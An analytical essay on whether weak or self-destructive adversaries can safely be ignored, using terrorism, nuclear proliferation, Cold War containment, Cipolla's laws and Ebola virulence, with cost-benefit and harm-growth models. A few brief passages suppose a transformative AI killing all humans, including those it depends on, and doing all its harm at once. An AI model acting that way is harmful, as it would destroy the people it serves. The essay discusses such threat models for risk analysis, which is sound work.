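# Whether a weak or self-destructive adversary can safely be ignored

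## What it means to call an adversary weak or self-destructive, and to ignore it

People often decide to ignore a possible danger because its source looks weak, keeps making mistakes, or would ruin itself by attacking. This reasoning is common in foreign policy and counterterrorism, and versions of it appear in arguments about epidemics, computer security and advanced AI. It is sometimes right, and following it saves money and lives that an anxious response would have wasted, but it is sometimes disastrously wrong. The question is what must be true of an adversary before anyone can safely ignore it.

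Drunk drivers are a small everyday example. They drive badly, wish nobody harm and are mostly a danger to themselves. According to *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026), a fact sheet from the US road safety agency NHTSA, 11,904 people died in 2024 in American crashes that involved a driver with a blood alcohol level of .08 or more. Of these, 7,247 (61%) were the impaired drivers, 1,483 were their passengers, and 3,174 were in other vehicles or not in a vehicle. NHTSA counts every fatal crash that involved an impaired driver and does not claim that alcohol caused each one. More than a third of the impaired drivers in those crashes survived. Impaired drivers accounted for most of the deaths, but that is a poor reason for other drivers to ignore them.

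For this question, an adversary is anything whose behaviour could seriously harm the observer, whether or not it intends harm. Examples include a drunk driver, a hostile state, a virus and a faulty program. Security specialists tend to use the word only for opponents with intentions. *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, published in 2012 by the US standards agency NIST, rates adversaries by their capability, intent and targeting. But its wider list of "threat sources" includes human error, equipment failure and natural disasters, because an administrator's mistake or a power cut can take down a server just as an attack can. The wider sense is more useful here because something with good intentions, or none, can still be dangerous to ignore.

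### Three grounds for dismissal

Dismissal is the judgement that an adversary needs no response because it is weak, incompetent or self-destructive. People conflate these grounds. All three appear in work on jihadist terrorism by the political scientist John Mueller, who has long argued that Americans exaggerate foreign threats. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) quote a former CIA officer, Glenn Carle, on al-Qaeda's weakness: "its capabilities are far inferior to its desires." On incompetence, they cite Michael Kenney, who interviewed officials and read court documents and found Islamic militants in the West poor at planning, prone to mistakes and slow to learn. In *The Stupidity of War*, Mueller (2021) calls the group Islamic State "amazingly self-destructive".

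A weak adversary is one that lacks the means to do serious harm now. The prediction that it cannot hurt us holds only while those means stay out of its reach. NIST's guide notes that the validity of any risk assessment is "bounded in time", because threats and surroundings change. A common reassurance about AI is that it is weak in this sense. For example, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites an international safety report's finding that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

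An incompetent adversary, by contrast, has some means but uses them badly. To call an adversary incompetent is to predict that it *will fail*, which concerns the odds of an attempt succeeding and not the damage if one does. Mueller describes al-Qaeda as "a fundamentally trivial entity that got horribly lucky once", and he finds this reassuring because no other terrorist attack, before or since, has done even a tenth as much destruction as the one of September 11, 2001. This is a fair point about frequency, but the quotation also describes fairly exactly how dismissing an adversary as incompetent goes wrong, since a single lucky attempt can do great damage.

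A self-destructive adversary acts, knowingly or not, in a way that ruins itself as well as its target. Here the word covers two predictions that people seldom separate: that the adversary will not dare to act, because it can see what would happen to it, and that it will not last, because it is already wrecking itself. The two are in tension, because once the adversary has acted, the first has failed and the second concerns only how long the harm will continue.

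Whether ruin restrains anyone depends on what the adversary makes of it. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied how states misread one another, observed in *Deterrence and Perception* that deterrence can misfire when the two sides disagree about how bad a punishment would be or how likely it is to arrive. His model for the disagreement over badness is Br'er Rabbit, the folk-tale animal who begs his captor not to throw him into the brier patch, where he is perfectly at home. With that in mind, self-destructive adversaries fall into three kinds:

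- Some know the cost and accept it. A suicide bomber has already counted his own death, and may count it as a gain. The possibility troubles even people who find the restraint argument attractive: AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post about "transformative AI", concedes that murder-suicide exists among humans.
- Some misjudge the cost. The drunk driver who feels fine is one, and so is a government that starts a war expecting it to be short. The ruin is real, but it plays little part in the decision because the decision-maker has put too low a figure on it.
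- Some have no view of the cost at all. A virus that kills its host makes no calculation that a worse outcome for the virus could tip.

The prospect of ruin does not hold the adversary back in any of these cases. "It would be suicide for them" is reassuring only if the adversary is aware of the danger, believes it is real and wants to avoid it. Mirror-imaging is the assumption, made without evidence, that an adversary weighs harms and benefits as the observer would. Without that assumption, the observer can only hope that the adversary will not last, and much depends on what it does before it collapses.

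Mueller adds a further explanation for threats that came to nothing. He argues that the imagined threats to American security since 1945 vanished because the challenger lacked the capacity, because it "obligingly self-destructed", or because the threat had hardly existed to begin with. The last explanation is a charge of threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger than the evidence supports. That charge can be correct even if no adversary was weak or self-destructive, since there may have been no adversary.

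### Ignoring, watching, containing, intervening

Dismissing an adversary is a judgement, and ignoring it is one of several possible responses. Four responses, in roughly increasing order of effort, are ignoring the adversary (doing nothing), watching it (gathering information), containing it (limiting what it can reach) and intervening (acting to stop it). For example, a motorist behind a weaving car can ignore it, keep an eye on it, or drop back to leave a gap, and a police officer can pull it over.

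Arguments for restraint are usually arguments against intervening, but listeners hear them as arguments for ignoring the adversary. The best-known example is the slogan that one should never interrupt an enemy who is making a mistake. *What is the original French for Napoleon's quote* (2018), a thread on the History Stack Exchange, traces it to accounts of the battle of Austerlitz in 1805. Napoleon could see enemy troops leaving the Pratzen heights. He asked Marshal Soult how long his men, hidden in the valley by fog and campfire smoke, would need to take the high ground. Soult said less than twenty minutes, and Napoleon decided to wait another quarter of an hour. This account comes from Dumas, Napoleon's quartermaster, who was probably present. The maxim first appears in Jomini's 1827 life of Napoleon, and Jomini was not at the battle, so he may have made it up. In either version, Napoleon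 waited only minutes, with the enemy in view and an assault force ready.

Mueller, whose book is subtitled "the case for complacency", also recommends ignoring adversaries less often than the subtitle suggests. He grants that complete complacency after September 11 would have been wrong, and would have gone after the al-Qaeda perpetrators directly while leaving Afghanistan's Taliban government alone. He writes that measures already largely in place in 2003 were enough to contain and deter Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Mueller and Stewart call the thousands of al-Qaeda sympathizers and would-be jihadists around the world hapless, "perhaps even pathetic", but say in the same passage that they are potentially dangerous and that policing to stop them is justified. So even a leading advocate of leaving such adversaries alone often means watching or containing them at modest expense.

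### When a response is worth its cost

How much response is enough? Mueller and Stewart use a standard test. The benefit of a security measure is the probability of a successful attack, multiplied by the losses from that attack, multiplied by the reduction in risk that the measure brings. The measure is worth having if the benefit is greater than the cost. In symbols, respond when

**e × p × L > C**

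where *p* is the chance of serious harm if nothing is done, *L* is the loss if the harm happens, *e* is the share of that harm which the response averts, and *C* is what the response costs. Mueller and Stewart applied the test to a rise of $75 billion a year in American security spending and judged the rise excessive.

Because the factors are multiplied, one factor close to zero is enough to defeat the case for responding, so the argument for dismissing an adversary can be short. According to Mueller and Stewart, the US Department of Homeland Security frequently added scores instead, with up to 20 points for the likelihood of an attack and up to 80 for the target's vulnerability and the consequences. A target could then qualify for protection even if nobody was ever going to attack it.

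The grounds for dismissing an adversary differ in which term they take to be small. Someone who calls an adversary weak is claiming that *L* is small, because even the worst it can do would cause little damage. The other grounds mostly concern *p*, which is the chance that the adversary acts multiplied by the chance that the act succeeds. "It is incompetent" means that the act will probably fail, and "It will not dare" means that the adversary will probably not act. "It will not last" is vaguer. It might mean that *p* is small, because the adversary will collapse before it acts, or that *L* is small, because the damage will stop when the adversary collapses. Both readings are doubtful if the adversary can do its damage quickly.

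None of this affects *e* or *C*. If intervening would be futile or ruinous, that is a good reason to hold back, whether the adversary is strong or weak. Much of Mueller's complaint about the Iraq war is of this kind, since he puts the deaths from it in the hundreds of thousands. A response that creates new enemies could even have a negative *e*. But these arguments are about the response, and they do not show that the adversary is harmless.

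*p* is the chance of harm *without* the response under consideration. A prisoner may look harmless partly because he is locked up, so his good record in prison is a poor reason to release him. Similarly, if existing measures were containing Saddam Hussein in 2003, that was a reason to keep them and a reason against invading Iraq as well.

Rearranging the rule gives a break-even probability, *C* / (*e* × *L*), above which a response is worthwhile. Each response has its own threshold. Watching usually has a low *C*, so it can be worthwhile at a *p* far too low to justify a war, and ignoring the adversary is right only when every useful response fails the test. But watching averts harm only if someone is prepared to act on what they see, so its *e* depends on the response that would follow. An adversary that adapts can lower *e* further. NIST's guide describes "threat shifting", in which attackers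 react to a new safeguard by delaying, picking a softer target, adding resources or changing method.

Incompetent adversaries presumably do less of that. Mueller and Stewart remark that most would-be terrorists show little cleverness or initiative, and that measures against them are therefore relatively inexpensive. If so, incompetence lowers *p*, which weakens the case for responding, but it also lowers *C*, which strengthens it. A small precaution may be better value against an incompetent adversary than against a competent one.

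The rule helps least when *L* is enormous and *p* is tiny, because the answer then depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. Mueller and Stewart acknowledge this worry but reply that the method is sound and the problem is how people use its results. They quote the security writer Bruce Schneier on worst-case thinking, which means imagining the worst possible outcome "and then acting as if it were a certainty". This means setting *p* to 1. Rounding a small *p* down to 0 is also a mistake, and a serious one if *L* is large.

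### The two views and where they part

Mueller argues that weak or self-destructive adversaries nearly always fail, and that routine surveillance and policing can deal with the rest. In his view, alarm about them has done more damage than they have, by wasting money and leading to unnecessary wars.

The opposing view is that an adversary's ruin does not help the people it harms in the process, and that repeated failures are weak evidence that a later attempt will also fail. When the possible loss is very large or permanent, a modest response is worthwhile even if most alarms turn out to be false.

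People on both sides can accept the rule. They disagree about what to put into it:

- whether fear of ruin really holds attackers back, and which ones;
- how much harm a self-destructive adversary can do before it is finished;
- what repeated failure shows about the next attempt;
- how often dismissal has proved wrong, and what the false alarms have cost;
- whether any of the answers carry over to AI systems that depend on people to keep them running, or that fail erratically.

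## The case for leaving such an adversary alone

Mueller's confidence that weak or self-destructive adversaries nearly always fail rests on more than the case of al-Qaeda. Other political scientists have counted cases and found that terrorist groups rarely get what they want and that badly governed states rarely manage to build nuclear weapons. People who favour restraint add that a frightened response can do more damage than the adversary, and that forecasters tend to forget that people will respond to a threat.

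### Terrorist groups seldom get what they want

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Max Abrahms (2006) tested the view, then common among political scientists, that attacking civilians effectively forces governments to change their policies. He compared the professed policy goals of all 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001 with what happened. The groups had achieved three of their 42 goals, or 7%. In those three cases, Hezbollah drove foreign peacekeepers and later the Israeli army out of southern Lebanon, and the Tamil Tigers won control of parts of Sri Lanka.

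Abrahms scored generously, counting partial successes as successes and crediting terrorism with every gain, even where something else, such as a peace process, may have helped. He did not count results he called "limited" as successes, but including them raises the rate only to 17%. For comparison, he cites a 34% success rate for economic sanctions, which themselves have a poor reputation.

All three successes went to groups that mostly attacked military targets, which achieved about a fifth of their 14 goals. Groups that mostly attacked civilians achieved none of their 28. Abrahms thinks this is because people infer a group's aims from the effects of its attacks. When a group kills civilians, people conclude that it wants to destroy their society, whatever it actually demands, and see no point in making concessions. He reports that only 15% of demonstrations in the Palestinian uprising of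 1987 to 1991 were violent, but 80% of Israelis thought the protesters' methods were mainly violent. Two thirds thought the uprising was against Israel's existence, not just its occupation of the West Bank and Gaza.

Abrahms's results are good evidence that attacking civilians defeats its own purpose, but much weaker evidence that terrorists are safe to ignore, because he measured whether groups got what they wanted, not how many people they killed. He separates "strategic effectiveness" from "combat effectiveness", which is the damage done. He records three failures and one limited success for al-Qaeda, which killed almost 3,000 people on September 11. He counts Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, as a failure. Abrahms also observes that groups tend to start with military targets and turn to civilians once they are stronger and better organized.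 If so, they become more dangerous to civilians just as their chances of political success disappear.

Failure did not end these groups, either. On average they had been active since 1978, and all were still active in 2001, so some groups can evidently go on failing for decades. The sample cannot be used to estimate how long terrorist groups usually last, because it leaves out groups that had collapsed by 2001 and any that had won and stopped.

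### Badly run states struggle to build the bomb

Jacques Hymans's *Botching the Bomb* (2012) makes a similar argument about states. All seven countries that began dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three had succeeded by 2012, after about 17 years on average, six had failed, and Iran's project was unresolved. Hymans blames bad management for the slowdown, which occurred even though nuclear know-how had spread.

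A bomb project needs many scientists to cooperate and think creatively, but dictators in states with weak institutions tend to manage them through fear and greed. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team how long he would need to get the first machine running. The man thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush, the expensive rotor cracked on its first test run. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium. Libya bought everything the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had to sell on the black market, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates.

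Hymans thinks outside pressure only partly explains why these projects stopped. The slowdown started at least 20 years before governments seriously enforced export controls and inspections under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Bombing could even backfire. After Israel bombed Iraq's half-built Osiraq reactor in 1981, Saddam released his top nuclear scientist from house arrest and committed himself to a dedicated weapons project. Hymans therefore advised "getting out of the way" in Iran and letting its leaders hinder their own programme.

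This is a strong argument because it explains both why the adversary fails and why interfering might help it succeed. But three successes in ten is not a small *p* when the loss is a hostile state with nuclear weapons. Hymans was also wrong about North Korea, which fitted his theory very well. In *Assessing North Korean Nuclear Intentions and Capacities*, Hymans (2008) argued that its highly personal dictatorship might not be capable of developing nuclear weapons. In 2012 he wrote that its first nuclear test, in 2006, had essentially fizzled and that its second, in 2009, had not worked properly. In 2017 North Korea tested a device of well over 100 kilotons, more than six times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The German broadcaster DW, citing the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, reports that the country may now have about 60 warheads and material for at least 30 more. Hymans had, however,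 said that its leaders badly wanted a bomb, and he had told readers to be ready for surprises.

Other scholars have since offered explanations. A seminar paper described in the Belfer Center's *Explaining North Korea's Unlikely Success* proposes that the Kim family had less to fear from coups and ethnic conflict than Saddam did, and so could give the programme more attention. This conflicts with Hymans's view that a dictator's attention ruins such projects. The political science site Good Authority suggests that states forced to rely on themselves start with worse technology but do better in the long run than states that buy it ready-made. Either explanation may be right, but an observer in 2008 would have needed to know it already to tell North Korea's programme from Iraq's.

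Iran is a poor test of this argument because its enemies did not leave it alone. Hymans was right to distrust official forecasts of an Iranian bomb, which had slipped from 2000 to 2005, then to 2010 and 2015. Iran is still not among the nine nuclear-armed states that SIPRI lists. But it is hard to say how much of this is due to mismanagement and how much to sanctions, sabotage and bombing. The bombing has also made Iran's nuclear programme harder to monitor. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran has not let UN inspectors return to any of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, or enter an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared to them last year.

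### The reaction can do the damage

Mueller argues in *Six Rather Unusual Propositions about Terrorism* that most of the harm from terrorism usually comes from fear and what people do out of fear, and that the direct damage is comparatively limited. He concludes that governments should try to reduce fear as cheaply as they can, and that doing nothing after an attack, or at least not overreacting, may be acceptable. In *Simplicity and Spook*, Mueller (2005) adds that overreaction can help bring about damage that terrorists want but cannot cause on their own.

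Osama bin Laden seemed to agree. In a video broadcast a few days before the American presidential election of 2004, he spoke of "bleeding America to the point of bankruptcy". He contrasted the $500,000 or so that al-Qaeda had spent on the September 11 attacks with the far larger cost to the United States (UPI, 2004). He also boasted that it was easy to "provoke and bait" the American government, according to a translation published by the religious-studies centre CESNUR. He said he need only send two fighters to the farthest point east to raise a cloth with al-Qaeda's name on it, and American generals would race there.

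If al-Qaeda had planned all along to lure the United States in, refusing to react would have taken away its main weapon. But bin Laden said this three years after the attacks, when he had every reason to present the American response as his own success. Abrahms notes that he had frequently cited the American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia, after attacks on US troops there, as proof that terrorism works. Expecting the United States to withdraw fits poorly with a plan to lure it in. After September 11 the United States increased its troops in the Persian Gulf fifteenfold, the reverse of what al-Qaeda had demanded. Bin Laden's figures were also unreliable. He put the American budget deficit at more than $1 trillion, when, according to CBS News, the expected figure for 2003 was $377 billion.

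Mueller's argument does not depend on whether bin Laden planned to provoke a response, because a response can do more harm than good either way.

Overreaction can also take the form of aid. In an interview with The Diplomat (2012), Hymans said that Washington had overestimated North Korea's nuclear progress since the early 1990s and had therefore given the regime aid. He thought the aid might have kept the regime alive long enough to build its "measly" nuclear capability. He may be right, although that capability is no longer small.

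The argument works best against adversaries that do most of their harm through other people's reactions, as terrorists do. It is much weaker against a virus, which makes people ill whether or not they panic. It also assumes that the observer has a good estimate of the direct damage, since otherwise a sensible precaution can look like hysteria. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2006), Mueller concedes that past exaggeration of threats does not prove that people are exaggerating them now.

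Mueller and Stewart suggest in *The Terrorism Delusion* that Americans overestimated al-Qaeda's importance and effectiveness because they were reluctant to believe that so trivial a group could have carried out something as monumental as September 11. This is plausible, though the attacks did real damage even if the group was trivial.

### Forecasts that leave out the response

Some forecasts exaggerate a danger because they assume people will drift into a disaster that they would in fact act to prevent. The philosopher Stefan Schubert calls this tendency "sleepwalk bias" in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, and forecasts about resource shortages and the Y2K bug, which threatened to make older software misread the year 2000.

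Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it. People also confuse predictions ("this will happen") with warnings ("this will happen unless we act"). A flat prediction of disaster may be more effective than a warning at getting people to act, in which case making the prediction reduces the chance that it comes true.

This is a fair criticism of many forecasts, but not a reason to do nothing. Y2K passed quietly after programmers spent years fixing software. Schubert says it would be dangerous to let the idea of sleepwalk bias weaken efforts against the gravest risks, because optimistic predictions may also defeat themselves.

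Suppose, for example, that a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 5% chance if it acts, and that the government will act only if experts put the chance above 20%. If the experts say 40%, the government acts and the chance falls to 5%. If they say 5%, the government does nothing and the chance stays at 40%. No single number they could announce would be right. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a blog post that builds on Schubert's, recommends conditional predictions instead, such as "40% if nobody acts, 5% if the government does". The government should use the 40% as its *p* when deciding whether to act, because the 5% already assumes a response.

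Someone who is confident that others will deal with a threat can reasonably stay out of it, but if everyone reasons this way, nobody deals with it. Schubert lists this free-rider problem among the conditions that make sleepwalking, or failing to act in time, more likely. People are also more likely to sleepwalk if the disaster arrives too fast or is hard to see coming, if more immediate concerns or conflicts get in the way, or if the problem is technically harder than they thought. Commenters on his post offered the First World War, the sinking of the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis as examples. One pointed out that a proper test would need a representative sample of warnings, which is hard to assemble.

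Schubert guesses that people predict too much sleepwalking on average but don't distinguish enough between situations where it is likely and those where it is not. Sleepwalking seems likely with an adversary that everyone has dismissed, since few people will be watching it and other concerns will easily draw attention away.

### Kennan's argument for patience

The American diplomat George Kennan (1947), in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, made one of the best-known predictions that an adversary would undo itself, 44 years before the Soviet Union broke up. He thought there was a strong possibility that Soviet power carried "the seeds of its own decay". He described a population worn out by war and forced labour, heavy industry built at the expense of farming, housing and transport, and a leadership with no settled way of handing on power. If the Communist Party ever lost its unity, he wrote,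 Russia might change "overnight from one of the strongest to one of the weakest" of societies.

Kennan recommended "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment" of Soviet expansion rather than ignoring the Soviet Union. He expected containment to work because Russia was by far the weaker party and its leaders, who had no timetable, would retreat when they met superior force. He also thought containment would greatly increase the strains on the Soviet system and so promote the "breakup or the gradual mellowing" of Soviet power. The later collapse fits his prediction, but it is little evidence of what would have happened if the United States had stood aside.

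The Soviet collapse also took a long time. Kennan asked readers to imagine containing Soviet power for ten to fifteen years, and the Soviet Union lasted another 44. A state that is failing in most respects can still be good at what its enemies have most reason to fear. Hymans remarks that the Soviet Union was bad at many things but good at "big science", and it tested its first atomic bomb two years after Kennan's article appeared. North Korea built its bomb despite a terrible famine in the 1990s.

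Soviet leaders had a similar belief about the West, since Communist doctrine taught that capitalism would destroy itself. Kennan found this reassuring, because a government that expects its enemy to fall anyway is in no hurry to attack. But each side could confidently predict the other's inevitable decay, and only the Soviet Union collapsed.

Like Mueller, Kennan disliked overreaction. He warned against threats, bluster and "superfluous gestures of outward 'toughness'", which could leave Soviet leaders unable to back down without losing face. According to Milestone Documents' *George F. Kennan*, he wanted to apply mainly economic and political pressure where it would do the most good, not everywhere at once. But American containment became largely military, and he later regretted not being more specific about its geographic limits.

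## The case that self-destruction does not protect others

The Soviet Union collapsed, as Kennan expected, but first it built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and sent troops into Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. Cases like this suggest that leaving a self-destructive adversary alone is risky, because it can harm itself without doing less harm to others. Its ruin protects other people only if it stops the adversary, and even then only from harm it has not yet done.

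### Cipolla's two axes

This distinction is the basis of Carlo Cipolla's *The Basic Laws of Human Stupidity*, a short essay that the Italian economic historian had printed privately in 1976. Cipolla imagines that Tom does something that affects Dick, and plots the result on a graph. The horizontal axis shows what Tom gains or loses, and the vertical axis shows what Dick gains or loses. This gives four types of people:

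| | Others gain | Others lose |
|---|---|---|
| **The actor gains** | Intelligent | Bandit |
| **The actor loses** | Helpless | Stupid |

Cipolla defines a stupid person as someone who harms others without gaining anything by it. He thinks most stupid people lose nothing either, and he calls those who also hurt themselves "a sort of super-stupid". A self-destructive adversary belongs in this group, even if it is clever.

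Cipolla argues that believing a stupid man "will only do harm to himself" confuses stupidity with helplessness. Helpless and stupid people can lose equally by their actions, so an observer can't tell which someone is from the harm he does to himself.

Cipolla measures each person's gains and losses by that person's own values. In his terms, a suicide bomber who counts his death as a gain is a bandit, and one who would have preferred to live is stupid. The difference matters to anyone trying to deter them, but both bombers kill other people.

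Cipolla's fourth law is that non-stupid people always underestimate the damage stupid people can do. He says they respond with complacency and contempt when they should be preparing a defence. He also thinks that reasonable people can foresee what a bandit will do, because the bandit wants something, whereas a stupid person attacks without a plan or any advantage to gain. This plausibly makes stupid people harder to predict, but Cipolla exaggerates when he says that no rational defence against them is possible. Containing an adversary often doesn't require understanding it. A crash barrier, for example, stops a car whatever the driver intended.

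Cipolla's fifth law, that a stupid person is more dangerous than a bandit, depends on adding up everyone's gains and losses. If a thief takes £100 from Dick, society as a whole is no poorer, but if a fool burns Dick's £100, the money is gone. Dick loses £100 either way, so the law gives him no reason to fear fools more than thieves.

It is unclear how seriously to take Cipolla's argument. He published the essay under the imprint of the "Mad Millers" and claimed to have found the same fraction of stupid people among manual workers, professors and Nobel laureates. No evidence could refute his first law, which holds that every estimate of the number of stupid people is too low. Tettamanzi and da Costa Pereira (2014), in *Testing Carlo Cipolla's Laws of Human Stupidity with Agent-Based Modeling*, point out that the first two laws together imply that stupid people are the overwhelming majority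 of any group. This seems to conflict with natural selection, which ought to weed them out. They simulated 72 combinations of assumptions, and stupid agents ended up as the majority in eight. The survival of these agents depended critically on their being hardier than others when someone harmed them.

The laws are satire, so they are not evidence of how common or dangerous self-destructive people are. The graph is still useful because its logical point doesn't depend on the jokes.

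A mathematical version makes the point more precisely. Kuperman, Bárcenas and Kuperman (2019), in *Cipolla's game*, turned the four types into strategies in a game. A player's score in each encounter is *p*, what the player does to itself, plus *q*, what the other player does to it. (This *p* is unrelated to the probability of harm in the rule for responding.) If everyone meets the same mix of players, the *q* part is the same for all and cancels out. The share *x* of players using a strategy then changes at the rate

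**x × (p − average p)**

Strategies that hurt their users therefore become rarer at a rate that doesn't depend on how much they hurt anyone else. This supports the expectation that self-destructive adversaries will disappear, but bandits, who have the highest *p*, take over.

The researchers also placed 100,000 players on a network, where each copied its most successful neighbour. Stupid players again died out. In some runs their temporary presence helped, because they separated cooperative players from bandits whom the cooperative players might have copied. But when stupid players could not change strategy, the population was poorer the more of them there were. A follow-up, *The destructive effect of human stupidity* (Bárcenas, Kuperman and Kuperman, 2020), let any player behave stupidly for a single turn. Once the chance of this passed about 35%, bandits replaced cooperative players as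 the majority. In these models the damage depends on how long self-harming behaviour persists, but the results follow from payoffs that the researchers chose, so they don't show how real people behave.

### How much harm comes before the collapse

Suppose that an adversary starts by doing harm at a rate *r*, that the rate grows by a proportion *g* each year, and that the adversary has a constant chance *h* per year of collapsing. After *t* years it would be doing harm at the rate *r*e^(*gt*), and the chance that it still exists is e^(−*ht*). Multiplying these and adding up over all future time gives

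**expected total harm = ∫ r e^(gt) e^(−ht) dt = r / (h − g), if h is greater than g**

With *h* = 0.5, the adversary lasts two years on average. If it does 1,000 units of harm a year and never grows, the expected total is 1,000 / 0.5 = 2,000. If its harm grows at *g* = 0.4, the expected total is 1,000 / (0.5 − 0.4) = 10,000, which is five times as much, even though the adversary is just as self-destructive.

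| Growth rate *g* | Expected total harm | Harm by the median adversary | Chance of more than 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1,400 | practically nil |
| 0.2 | 3,300 | 1,600 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 1,900 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.49 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 54 |
| 0.5 | no finite value | 2,000 | 1 in 51 |

When *g* equals *h*, growth exactly offsets the falling chance that the adversary is still there. Each future year adds 1,000 to the expected total, so the total grows without limit. If *g* is above *h*, later years add more than earlier ones.

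Real harm can't be infinite, since the adversary eventually runs out of victims or something else changes. The result means that total harm depends on how long the process can run and how much there is to destroy, and that the adversary's own collapse no longer limits it. Over 50 years, an adversary with *g* equal to *h* does an expected 50,000 units of harm, but one with *g* = 0.6 does almost 1.5 million.

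People get this wrong because, as the third column shows, half of these adversaries collapse after doing 2,000 units of harm or less, even when the expected total has no limit. Someone who had watched ten of them collapse would probably have seen nothing alarming. Almost all the expected harm comes from the few that happen to last. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes the general result, which it credits to Reed and Hughes. If things grow exponentially and have a fixed chance of dying, their sizes at death follow a power law, a distribution in which very large cases are rare but far more common than a bell curve would suggest. *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19* (2020) applies a similar mechanism to pandemic case counts.

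The formula assumes that *g* and *h* stay constant, but they seldom do. Victims fight back, for example, and an adversary may become more fragile as it grows. *h* also includes other people's efforts to stop the adversary, so it would fall if they gave up. If an adversary does all its harm at once, as an AI system might by killing the people it depends on, how quickly it collapses afterwards makes no difference.

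### Pathogens that kill too fast

Many people believe that very lethal diseases die out because a germ that kills its host destroys its own habitat. *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases* traces the idea to the pathologist Theobald Smith, who argued that natural selection would work against highly virulent strains, though his theory was more complex than most summaries suggest. For much of the 20th century, biologists expected pathogens to become mild over time.

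Roy Anderson and Robert May changed this view around 1980, as *Death is overrated* recounts. They agreed that killing the host shortens the time in which a pathogen can spread, but argued that virulence might bring benefits that outweigh this cost. A strain that multiplies faster in the body may make the host sicker and also more infectious. Selection favours whichever strain infects the most people overall. In a simple model, the number that one case infects when nobody is immune is

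**R₀ = b / (a + c)**

where *b* is the number of people a patient infects per day, *a* is the daily rate at which patients die and *c* is the rate at which they recover. This has the same form as *r*/*h*, with infections in place of harm.

Suppose a strain has *b* = 0.2, and *a* and *c* are both 0.05. Patients are infectious for ten days on average, half of them die, and each infects two others. A deadlier strain has *a* = 0.15, so its patients are infectious for only five days and three quarters die. If each patient infects 0.3 people a day, the deadlier strain produces 1.5 new cases per patient and the milder strain outcompetes it, but at 0.5 people a day it produces 2.5 and outcompetes the milder strain.

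How virulent a pathogen becomes depends on how much its transmission increases with virulence. According to *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*, theory predicts maximum virulence if transmission keeps rising in proportion, and intermediate virulence if the gains diminish. It does not predict a harmless pathogen in either case. *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* adds that the standard results assume transmission by contact between an infectious host and a susceptible one. They may not hold if the pathogen also spreads through water, insects or contaminated objects.

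Ebola is an important exception because it can spread from the dead, so killing its host limits its spread less than the old theory supposed. In *Postmortem Stability of Ebola Virus*, Prescott, Bushmaker and colleagues (2015) recovered live virus from macaques up to seven days after death. West African funerals often involve washing and touching the body, and *Secondary Infections with Ebola Virus in Rural Communities* found that contact with people who had died at home drove transmission in rural Liberia and Guinea. Isolating patients before they died was associated with 88% fewer secondary infections. In *Can Ebola Virus evolve to be less virulent in humans?*, Sofonea, Aldakak and colleagues modelled transmission through ordinary contact, sex and dead bodies, and concluded that this life cycle selects for high virulence.

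Experts had good reasons to expect the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014 to stay small. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (Honigsbaum, 2017) reports that eleven earlier large outbreaks had tended to limit themselves, except where hospitals with poor hygiene amplified them. In May 2014 David Heymann, who had worked on several outbreaks, said that with proper hygiene and barrier nursing Ebola was "too virulent to sustain its transmission". Pierre Rollin, of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, returned from Guinea that month believing that cases had peaked and the outbreak would soon end on its own. The World Health Organization (WHO) did not declare an international emergency until August 8.

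Health authorities had recorded 28,616 cases and 11,310 deaths by April 2016 (WHO Ebola Response Team, 2016, *After Ebola in West Africa*). The virus seems to have been much the same as before. Laboratory tests in *Assessing the contribution of interferon antagonism to the virulence* did not support claims that the new strain was unusually virulent. The Response Team put R₀ at between 1.71 and 2.02 in the three worst-hit countries, well within the range of 1.3 to 4.7 for earlier outbreaks. Most patients died or recovered within weeks, but each had infected almost two more people on average, so the epidemic kept growing.

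The Response Team attributes the size of the epidemic mainly to how long growth lasted and how many people were at risk. New cases in Guinea doubled every 1.9 weeks at the height of its epidemic, but this lasted only nine weeks, and the country ended up with 32 confirmed cases per 100,000 people. In Sierra Leone, cases doubled every 5.1 weeks, but growth lasted 22 weeks and the country ended up with 137 per 100,000. Late detection had made the epidemic worse. Health officials and their partners took nearly three months to identify the virus in Guinea, and by then it was "firmly entrenched", according to WHO's *Factors that contributed to undetected spread of the Ebola virus* (2015).

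People ended the epidemic mainly by finding and isolating patients and burying the dead safely. The evidence for this is observational but consistent. In remote parts of Liberia, a programme of rapid isolation raised the share of patients isolated from 28% to 81% and cut the typical length of an outbreak from 53 days to 25. When the virus reached Lagos, a city of more than 20 million people, a quick response held it to 15 confirmed cases. Heymann's remark that Ebola was its own worst enemy was therefore partly right, but misleading on its own, because much of the containment depended on hygiene and nursing that he took for granted.

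A virus that cannot last in a population can still destroy much of it. Self-limitation does have some effect, since *Transmission models indicate Ebola virus persistence in non-human primate populations is unlikely* cites evidence that deadlier new viruses are, on average, less likely to establish themselves in humans. The study also finds that Ebola would probably die out if left to circulate among apes, but it reports that the virus is thought to have caused massive declines in Central Africa's apes.

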